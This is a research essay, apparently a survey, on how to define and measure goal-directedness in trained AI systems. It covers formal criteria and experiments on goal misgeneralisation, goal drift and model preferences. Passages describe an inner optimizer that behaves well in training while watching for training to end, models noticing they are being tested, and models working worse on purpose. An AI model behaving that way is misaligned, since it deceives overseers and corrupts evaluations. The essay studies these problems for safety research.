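*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that whether a system is an agent at all depends on an arbitrary choice of reference frame. One of the four properties it considers is individuality, which depends on the frame because nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. Another is being the source of one's actions, because one reasonable choice of causal variables reveals an agent and another does not. Doubrovinski's results limit how much is arbitrary here. His definitions use no distances or prescribed shapes, and his individuals stay the same under any computable redescription that preserves the set of possible interventions. Once we fix what the cells are and what counts as changing one, the dynamics determine everything else except the threshold, and he studies all thresholds together. Whoever writes a cellular automaton's rule has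 already fixed its cells, but we still have to choose which parts of an animal or a neural network to intervene on.

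## What would it mean for a trained system to have a goal?

Demski and Garrabrant assume that Emmy has goals. Their paper begins with a designer who wants an AI system to achieve something in the real world, and Emmy wants to choose the best action she can. The assumption is harmless in a thought experiment, because they can give Emmy any goals they like. It becomes a problem in subsystem alignment, where a search through many candidate programs might turn up one with an aim of its own, because avoiding such programs requires being able to recognise them.

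Demski and Garrabrant address this question in one sentence, where they concede that "optimization" and "search" are ambiguous terms and apply them to any algorithm that "can be naturally interpreted" as doing significant computational work to find something that scores highly on an objective. They don't say whose interpretation counts as natural or how much work is significant, and they give no test. They come close to the same question when they allow that a toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything, but they leave it open there too. The 2018 list therefore mentions only in passing the problem of how to tell whether a given system has goals. Emmy, the paper's example of an embedded agent, doesn't need to settle this in order to act, but an engineer examining a trained network from outside might.

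### Any behaviour maximises something

One might try to identify agents by their utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and decision theorists have long argued that a sensible agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of such a function. They use coherence arguments to show what goes wrong otherwise. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and who will pay a penny for each improvement, can keep repeating the same three trades until they run out of money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued on such grounds that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent.

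In late 2018 Rohin Shah pointed out that this condition excludes nothing. If a utility function assigns 1 to the full history of what a system does and 0 to every other history, the system maximises that function whatever it does. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, which is optimal if its utility function rewards exactly those twitches. Even the person trading drinks in a circle is rational if they value a life containing that series of trades. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, maximising one cannot distinguish a system with goals from a system without them.

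Few people dispute Shah's logic, but they disagree about how much it matters. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) found him broadly right, though it treats the issue as more complex than he did, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that coherence is consistent with any history of behaviour. Some readers think Yudkowsky claimed only that if a system cares about outcomes, it does best to maximise expected utility. Shah's construction does not refute that claim, but the claim leaves open which systems care about outcomes. Others argue that a training process that grades results will mark down strategies that go in circles, so it is unlikely to produce a system with an elaborate preference for twitching in a particular way. AI Impacts similarly argues that pressure towards coherence in practice pushes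 systems towards goals, even though coherence does not logically require them. These are reasons to expect trained systems in general to have goals, but they do not help anyone check whether a particular system has one.

### The intentional stance

Most attempts at a criterion start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Taking the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. Dennett held that we are justified in describing a system this way when doing so helps us predict what it does.

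By Dennett's criterion, the twitching creature doesn't count as having a goal. Nobody can write down its utility function without first knowing every twitch, so the function can't be used to predict any of them. But if we assume that a mouse wants cheese, we can predict what it will do in a maze it has never entered. The criterion also allows for degrees, since a description can be more or less useful.

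In 2018 Laurent Orseau and two colleagues turned the idea into a statistical comparison. They calculated the probability, given a system's observed behaviour, that it is an agent pursuing some goal and not "just a device" that turns inputs into outputs. Any such method is limited because it considers only what the system actually does. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues give the example of a rock that is ideally suited to stopping the water in a pipe, but only because it happens to be exactly the right size to block it. They wanted a definition that would exclude the rock.

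### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. They build on Dennett's remark that agents are systems "moved by reasons". If a system acts for a reason, it would act differently if the reason no longer held. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set another price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent by this definition.

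They make this precise with causal graphs, in which each variable is a node and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses a direction $D$, left or right. The floor is icy, so its final position $X$ matches its choice with probability $p=0.75$, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The variable $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The ordinary graph is $D \to X \to U$, and nothing in it distinguishes the mouse from a chain of falling dominoes.

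Kenton and colleagues therefore add a second layer. Each variable gets a mechanism variable, which describes how the original depends on its causes. The mechanism of $X$ is the slipperiness $p$, the mechanism of $U$ is the placement of the cheese $q$, and the mechanism of $D$ is the mouse's decision rule. Intervening on an ordinary variable changes what happens in one trial, for example by pushing the mouse to the left once. Intervening on a mechanism changes the rules for every trial, so the mouse has time to learn about the change. The experimenter then observes how the mouse behaves once its learning has settled.

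With the original numbers, going right gets the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. The experiment has four steps:

1. Change $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. The two probabilities swap, and the mouse learns to go left. Its decision rule therefore depends on the mechanism of $U$.
2. Restore $q$ and change $p$ to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. Choosing left now gets the cheese 70% of the time, and the mouse switches again. Its decision rule also depends on the mechanism of $X$.
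3. Make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, and vary $p$ once more. The mouse no longer responds, which shows that its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese.
4. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice, and vary $q$. The mouse does not respond to this either, so it had been adapting because of what its choice brings about.

The algorithm labels $D$ a decision and $U$ a utility, meaning something the agent values for its own sake. It gives $X$ neither label. In a graph where no mechanism responds to any other, the algorithm finds no agents.

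The method can correct mistakes that are easy to make from the ordinary graph. Some researchers had worried that a content recommender might push users towards extreme opinions, because extreme users are easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. In the ordinary graph, this seems to remove any incentive to change opinions. But suppose engineers fit the user model to past clicks. If people's opinions had responded differently to recommendations, those clicks would have been different, and so would the model and the recommendations the system learned to make. By the test of adaptation, the system is then influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

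Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on where one looks for adaptation. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced different behaviour. The trained system, whose behaviour no longer changes, is in general not an agent.

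This result is awkward for the problem that Demski and Garrabrant raised, because they were worried about a trained system with an aim of its own, and the definition usually assigns the aim to the training. The words "in general" allow exceptions, though. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because one can tell a person that the consequences of an action have changed. A network with fixed weights that reads about such a change in its input and acts accordingly would seem to qualify for the same reason.

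Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions, some of them strong. Agents must respond perfectly to every change, and the experimenter must be able to replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule. The procedure also fails to separate agents that share a utility. If a person and a robot are working for the same end, it assigns all the decisions to one agent.

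### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to the predictive part of Dennett's view. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

Goals do not determine behaviour unless we also know how competent the system is. MacDermott and colleagues deal with this by considering every level of success that the system could achieve. For each level, they take the most random way of behaving that achieves it, so that the model assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. When there is a single decision $D$, made after observing $S$, these models have the form

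$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]\big).$$

The number $\beta$ is the degree of rationality. At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the model chooses the better action more and more reliably. If there are $n$ actions to choose from, the score of a system that behaves according to $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D\mid S)-\log\tfrac1n\right].$$

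In a maze with two arms, the experimenter puts food in either arm with equal probability, and the mouse can see which arm has the food. Every model in the family amounts to "the mouse goes to the food with probability $a$", for some $a$. If the mouse actually does so with probability $r$, the best model has $a=r$. Guessing at random leaves one bit of uncertainty about each choice, and the best model leaves $h(r)$ bits, where $h(r)$ is the uncertainty about an event of probability $r$. The score is the difference, $1-h(r)$.

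| Trials in which the mouse reaches the food | Goal-directedness towards food |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 80% | about 0.28 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 20% | about 0.28 bits |
| 0% | 1 bit |

The score falls quickly, so a mouse that succeeds four times out of five gets little more than a quarter of the maximum. The scores in the lower half of the table follow from the definition, because $\beta$ can be negative. A mouse that never reaches food it can see is as unlikely to be behaving at random as one that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and note that any system that does worse than chance could be given a negative score.

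"Measuring Goal-Directedness" proves that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves a system's goal-directedness score unchanged. A system also scores zero for any goal that it cannot affect. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, so one cannot directly compare the score of a mouse that makes one choice with that of a robot that makes a thousand.

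MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a small simulated world, a windy grid with a cliff along the top row and a goal in the corner. When they widened the goal from one square to four, the best behaviour's score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. They also had a neural network search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, and that score stayed between about 32 and 35. The simulated agent always headed for the nearest goal square, so a narrower goal than the one the researchers had set explained its movements better. The search can miss the best utility function, since with a single goal square it found a score of 34.3, below the 37.8 for the real reward. Its scores are therefore only lower bounds.

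### Who chooses the variables?

To measure goal-directedness towards food, somebody has to have thought of food. MacDermott and colleagues also define a score for a set of target variables, which is the highest score for any utility function over those variables. This is useful when nobody knows what a system is after, but the choice of variables can change the result completely. Consider four mice in the same maze. The first always goes to the food, the second always avoids it, the third always turns left, and the fourth chooses at random. Their scores, in bits, depend on the targets:

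| Mouse | Whether it gets food | Which arm it enters | Which arm it enters and where the food is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the food | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids the food | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shah's argument applies again in the last column. Once a utility function can refer to both the situation and the mouse's response to it, some function fits any consistent habit perfectly, so the measure distinguishes only consistent mice from random ones. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this and recommend choosing target variables that exclude the system's own actions. They mention that one could instead penalise complicated utility functions. Their example is a language model, which would trivially appear to be directed at whatever text it produces. To get a more informative result, one would have to look at the text's effects.

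This remedy requires separating a system's actions from their outcomes, which can be difficult, as the maze shows. Entering the left arm is the third mouse's action, but being in the left arm is also an outcome a mouse could want. Where an agent's boundary lies therefore affects what its goals appear to be.

*Discovering Agents* has a similar weakness, which Kenton and colleagues discuss. If a modeller leaves the cheese out of the graph, the algorithm will label the mouse's position as something the mouse values for its own sake. If the modeller leaves out the mouse's choice, the algorithm will label the position a decision. The results also depend on the graph's level of detail. For a common reinforcement learning design in which one part chooses actions and another estimates rewards to guide them, the algorithm finds two agents in a detailed graph and one in a coarser graph. Kenton and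 colleagues say the labels depend on the frame set by the choice of variables.

MacDermott and colleagues add that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. This is a fair criticism of the mathematics, but in practice repeated trials do something to separate mechanism variables from ordinary ones, because a change to a mechanism persists through all the trials, while a change to an ordinary variable affects only one.

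Causal graphs give some protection against arbitrary choices. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect some target only through certain intermediate variables, it is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. So an observer interested in a system's plans for next week can look for evidence in what it does about tomorrow. The theorem also shows a limit of the measure, because in such cases behaviour aimed at a means looks just like behaviour aimed at an end. Kenton and colleagues can tell the two apart, as they do with the mouse's position and the cheese, but only by breaking the link between means and end.

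### Can behaviour settle the matter?

Suppose we build a clockwork mouse that always steers towards the smell of cheese. In the two-armed maze it scores 1 bit, the same as a live mouse that never misses. The experimenter then installs a device that moves the cheese to the opposite arm whenever a mouse turns towards it. After enough trials, a live mouse might learn to turn away from the cheese to get it, but the clockwork mouse will keep turning towards it. By the definition in *Discovering Agents*, only the live mouse is an agent.

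MEG does not distinguish the live mouse from the clockwork mouse when the experimenter calculates it for each maze separately. In the new maze the clockwork mouse never gets the cheese, but it still scores 1 bit because consistent failure counts as much as consistent success. Their scores differ only if the experimenter combines trials from both mazes and gives the mice a way to tell which maze they are in. The live mouse then scores 1 bit and the clockwork mouse, which succeeds half the time, scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues suggest extending their measure to behaviour under interventions, but leave this to future work.

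They regard their measure's dependence on the range of situations observed as its main drawback compared with the earlier method. Two nearly identical systems can receive very different scores if they differ only in their first move, because that move may take them to different parts of the world. The wrong goal can also predict behaviour well in familiar conditions merely because it coincides with the real one there. The hardest case of this kind is one Demski and Garrabrant described, an inner optimizer that performs well in training while it looks for signs that training has ended. During training, the hypothesis that it wants what its trainers want would predict almost everything it does. An experimenter using the method of Kenton and colleagues could in principle expose it, but only by convincing it that training was over.

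Behaviour may also be the wrong evidence because it does not show how a system finds its responses. A table that listed a response to every situation, including every rule change an experimenter could announce, would pass both tests. On Dennett's view it would have goals, since talk of goals would predict its behaviour as well as it predicts anyone's. But the table does no computational work to find its responses, so it is not an optimizer in Demski and Garrabrant's sense. Conversely, a chess program whose screen has been unplugged still searches for good moves, although it no longer affects anything and its MEG is zero. The two later definitions concern what a system does or would do, while Demski and Garrabrant's 2018 definition concerns how it works inside, so the later two are not more exact versions of it.

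In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo consider a machine with internal states and try to read each state as a belief about a hidden situation. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot directly see what situation it is in. The machine counts as an agent if some way of reading its states as beliefs is consistent with how those states change and what the machine does. This test does not depend on how the machine came to exist, so a frozen trained system could qualify without considering its training process. However, the beliefs need not match the machine's actual surroundings. Even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as influencing the hidden situation, although such "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

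MacDermott and colleagues think that understanding the algorithms inside a network could reveal which variables its goals concern, and that the findings could still hold when circumstances change. In 2024 they judged such methods too immature to rely on, but the methods' promise is one reason researchers look for planning inside networks as well as measuring how goal-directed trained models' behavior is.

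### Is the goal only in the observer's description?

If every test depends on an observer's choice of variables, the goal may never have been in the system. Gardner and Baulin (2025) argue roughly this in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* In their view, a neural network is really multiplying and transforming large arrays of numbers. Beliefs, goals and intentions are "interpretive glosses" on these operations, and calling something a plan adds nothing to the mathematical description. They also complain that general definitions of agents tend to include thermostats and even soap bubbles. They reserve full agency for systems that produce and maintain themselves, and believe that at present only living organisms do so.

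Gardner and Baulin's premise is true, but it proves less than they suggest. Every description of a network above the level of its arithmetic is a gloss in this sense, just as "the water is boiling" is a gloss on the motion of molecules. MEG can test whether a gloss helps us predict behavior. Knowing that the mouse wants food reduces our uncertainty about each choice by up to one bit, whereas knowing only Shah's artificial utility function for the twitching creature gives us no predictive help until the twitching is over. Gardner and Baulin grant that the language of agency is a useful heuristic. Dennett would say that for a system to have a goal is just for that heuristic to work well on it.

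*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes the objection more carefully. It claims that agency depends on the choice of reference frame, as an answer to Dennett's puzzle of what principle could decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot is an agent. Both tests are consistent with that claim, and Kenton and colleagues had called their own labels "frame-dependent" three years earlier.

A quantity can depend on a frame and still be real. The speed of a train is one example. Physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, so observers who choose different frames can still check each other's results. Tests for goals have only a few partial rules of this kind. One theorem relates a system's score for a target to its score for the intermediate variables, and another rule is that rescaling a utility function makes no difference. No conversion is known for two observers with unrelated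 sets of variables, and they could disagree about a system's goals without either having made a mistake.

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, try to reduce the observer's role by finding variables that belong to the system. They accept that appearances can mislead. Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines whose sensors connect directly to their motors, seem to chase or flee from things although, on Horibe and Suzuki's account, they contain no model of anything. To address this, Horibe and Suzuki distinguish an observer's summary of a system from the system's summary of itself. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, shuts down its genes for respiration when it gets warmer, because in its usual surroundings warmth comes before a shortage of oxygen. The bacterium has in effect compressed its circumstances into one quantity, temperature, which then controls its chemistry. On this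 account, an agent has expectations of its own and corrects itself when events depart from them.

This reply to the objection is incomplete. Horibe and Suzuki admit that observers still have to discover which variables a system uses, although they insist that discovering a variable differs from inventing one. As evidence that the expectation belongs to the bacterium, they point out that bacteria can evolve to weaken the link when warmth no longer precedes a lack of oxygen. But that is adaptation by a lineage over generations, and Kenton and colleagues would credit it to the process that created the bacterium, as they do with the thermostat and its designers. For artificial systems, Horibe and Suzuki mainly distinguish objectives that a system generates for itself from objectives that somebody assigned to it, and they place trained networks in the second group. This distinction concerns only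 where a goal came from, and a network that single-mindedly pursued an objective it had picked up in training would be no less of a problem for the people who trained it than one that had generated its own.

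## What have tests for goals in trained systems found?

The mouse in the two-armed maze was imaginary, but researchers have also tested trained systems. They first tested small networks that play video games, and later large language models, which can act in a simulated world by writing commands. Almost all the evidence from these tests is behavioural.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained reinforcement learning agents to play it, rewarding them only for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles and ran to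 the end, usually ignoring the coin.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, as distinct from a failure of capability, in which an agent dies or gets stuck. A computer generates each level afresh, so the agent could not have succeeded by memorising a series of moves. It dealt with obstacles it had never met and still reached the right-hand side. Someone who assumed it was trying to get there could predict its behaviour in new levels, which is what Dennett requires of a goal.

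The agent's goal is harder to identify. In training, moving right, reaching the wall and reaching the coin always went together. To separate moving right from reaching the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it and the part that chooses actions seemed to favour different things. The experiment also doesn't rule out some untested goals, such as getting as far as possible from the starting point, which would have produced the same behaviour.

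The agent may not have been completely indifferent to the coin, since it missed the coin less often than Langosco and colleagues estimated for an agent that could not see it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later attempt to correct the agent's goal, reports a similarly ambiguous advantage of 3.63% for an agent trained in the standard way, and suggests that the agent may simply have been good at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

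Small changes in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. Without such variety, training may not determine a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues rewarded another agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, though nothing in its training had made colour more important than shape.

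They state that none of this demonstrates mesa-optimization, the case that worried Demski and Garrabrant, because an agent can run to the right without searching for ways to do so.

### Ability and the use of ability

A system that does badly at a task may be unable to do it, or it may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and object that earlier measures, including MEG, mix it up with ability. Their score is

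$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}}-R_{\text{random}}},$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities.

In one task, the model has to choose two blocks and build the tallest tower it can. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure each one as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make 17 cm. Suppose a model could average 16.8 cm by measuring as carefully as it can, but actually averages 16.2 cm. Its score is $(16.2 - 15)/(16.8 - 15) = 1.2/1.8$, or about 0.67. A less capable model that averaged 16.2 cm because it could do no better would score 1.

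The difficulty is to find $R_{\text{able}}$, which nobody can observe directly. Everitt and colleagues estimate it in three steps:

1. They ask the model only to find the height of one block, and record its errors over many trials.
2. They simulate the tower task by adding an error from these records to the true height of each block and choosing the two blocks that then look tallest.
3. They repeat the simulation 10,000 times and average the true heights of the resulting towers.

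The other tasks work in the same way, with more abilities to measure separately:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from blocks of unknown height | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
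| Plan and Execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it, despite interference | The same, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this with blocks of unknown height | All of the above |

The interference is a 20% chance that a random action replaces the model's own and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage appears. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They ran each task and subtask 30 times for three, four and five blocks. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies.

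Most models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and then built a poor pair of towers from the readings it had. In Plan and Execute, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high, although no model did the task perfectly. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they could build a prescribed arrangement almost without error but did no better than the others at the full task.

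The paper shows the scores only in a chart, but *GDM paper*, a short online commentary, reports that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 score over 95% and even GPT-4 scores over 70%. The commentary concludes that the measure is mostly saturated and cannot show whether later models are more goal-directed until someone finds tasks on which they fall short. Everitt and colleagues emphasise the shortfall in the same results, though they admit that it is too small to be certain for the two best models. The saturation matters more for comparing newer models, since these eight models are now well over a year old.

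To check whether the models simply do worse in long conversations, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through all the subtasks in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves. Encouragement helped only a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its estimated ability.

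Everitt and colleagues found that the models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on all four tasks. The order was similar when they measured how persistently models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, except for the Gemini models. They take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not of the task. But every task involved stacking blocks, and they would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

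The method also assumes that models try hard at the small subtasks. If a model is careless on these too, its estimated ability will be too low and its score too high. The score covers only the goal given in the prompt. A model that learned in training to finish quickly may stop measuring because it is pursuing speed, so a low score does not show that it has no goals.

### A key that opens nothing

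In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a model OpenAI released in 2025, a written map of a grid and asked it to walk to a marked square, one step at a time. About 97% of its moves were optimal on grids seven squares wide, and about 79% on grids fifteen squares wide. Its performance showed no statistically significant change when the grid was reflected or rotated, or when the start and destination were swapped, although an agent that had learned only to move right would have failed under these changes.

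Arghal and colleagues then added objects. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached its destination in every run. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. A third layout had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, and the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the destination slightly less often than on the same grid without a key.

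Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar. They trained an agent in mazes where it needed keys to open chests, and rewarded it only for the chests. Chests were plentiful in training and keys were scarce. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Keys had been worth collecting throughout that agent's training, whereas GPT-OSS-20B had a written instruction that made the key irrelevant. Arghal and colleagues suspect that GPT-OSS-20B associated keys with progress because of what it had learned about games. If they are right, the goal in the prompt explains most of what the model does, and habits from training explain some of the rest. Their evidence comes from one fairly small model in a very simple world.

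### Do models keep the goals they are given?

A goal should also last. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave models a goal in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and then exposed them to pressure towards a competing goal. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but all the models drifted to some extent.

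Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Each model managed a simulated investment fund and had to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging it to protect the environment. If a model invests its whole budget, its drift score is the share held in stocks that serve the wrong goal. Over 30 steps the newer models showed essentially no drift, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

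The result changed when the newer models took over a fund from GPT-4o-mini after it had already drifted from the goal. Given the earlier conversation and the same instructions, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further over the next ten steps. When allowed to reason first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

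Some of this apparent drift may be misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only after Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Recovery also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, nearly all the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues ran each experiment only five or ten times, always with two opposed goals and a fairly obvious right answer. The models they tested all date from 2025 or earlier.

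*Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift in long conversations settles at a finite level rather than growing without limit, and that simple reminders of the goal lower that level.

### Are stated preferences goals?

Other researchers ask models to choose between outcomes and look for a utility function that fits the answers. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues reported that language models have coherent preferences, and that larger, more capable models are more coherent. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) disputes the strength of this result. It argues that finding a utility function to fit a fixed set of choices is too easy, and that tests should check whether the preferences hold when the details of the options change. By this test current models are less coherent than the earlier work suggested, and whether a model reasons before answering affects its coherence more than its size does.

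The mathematics shows why a fit alone means little. A language model that must answer with a single token gives each option $i$ a number $u_i$, and chooses it with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}.$$

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that economists use this formula for human choices, with $u_i$ as the utility of an option. On any single menu, the formula fits every model automatically, much as Shah's construction fits every behaviour. The fitted utilities are informative only if they also predict choices from other menus. The paper reports that models are coherent about economic content, but treats their sensitivity to irrelevant features of a question as a separate matter. In a check that most work on goals lacks, the researchers trained a model to have two known levels of risk aversion, and their method recovered both from menus the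 model had never seen. The method can therefore find a utility function when a model has one, but it may also fit one to a model whose preferences are less stable.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. The answers contained large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. Because the models were judging somebody else's preferences, this is stronger evidence against using them as advisers than against their having preferences of their own.

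Even if a model's preferences are coherent, they may have no effect on what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different animals or adopting different policies. The utilities they fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the task and low in the other. Three other language models judged which version's piece was better, without being told which outcome was at stake.

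| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could have written better and that the judges could recognize better writing. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it. However, even the low-ranked outcomes were often good, since they still saved lives in three of the four domains. The harmful outcomes did affect the work, but Zhou and Ackerman picked them because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the effect may reflect that training rather than a preference.

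*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares the goals that five models and people chose when free to decide what to practise. Most of the models picked easier goals than people did and repeated their choices more often. Most also tended to take the first goal on the list, which looks more like an effect of list order than a preference for that goal.

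### Following, holding and seeming to hold a goal

Behavioural tests can distinguish a system that follows its current instructions from one that persists with an earlier goal. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to reducing emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. These two models may have kept the old goal, failed to register the change, or imitated their own earlier moves, and the trades look the same in each case.

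A model that keeps its goal in one test may abandon it in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted 30 steps of pressure from stakeholders, but when a user told it to pursue the opposite goal, it usually obeyed the user over the system prompt. GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run. Menon and colleagues found little correlation between obeying the system prompt in this conflict and resisting drift. A claim that a model keeps its goal therefore needs to specify the kind of pressure it was tested under.

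It is much harder to tell whether a model only seems to hold a goal. Menon and colleagues saw signs in some transcripts that models had noticed they were being tested, and a model that behaves well for that reason might behave differently outside the test. Poor work does not prove inability either, since the models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment wrote worse when the prize was harmful, even after the researchers had removed open refusals. A model that did this on Everitt and colleagues' subtasks would appear less able than it is, and therefore more goal-directed.

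Mistakes are also ambiguous because a model that walks away from its destination may not be trying to reach it, or may be trying but have its location wrong. The moves alone don't distinguish these explanations, so Arghal and colleagues also examined the network's internal states for a map of the grid.

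## Which abstractions would different minds share?

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the point that two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have very different internal structures. If two minds differed in this way, neither could count on finding its own concepts in the other. For example, GPT-OSS-20B might not divide its world into squares, walls and doors as its testers do, although someone who searches it for a map of a grid assumes that it does.

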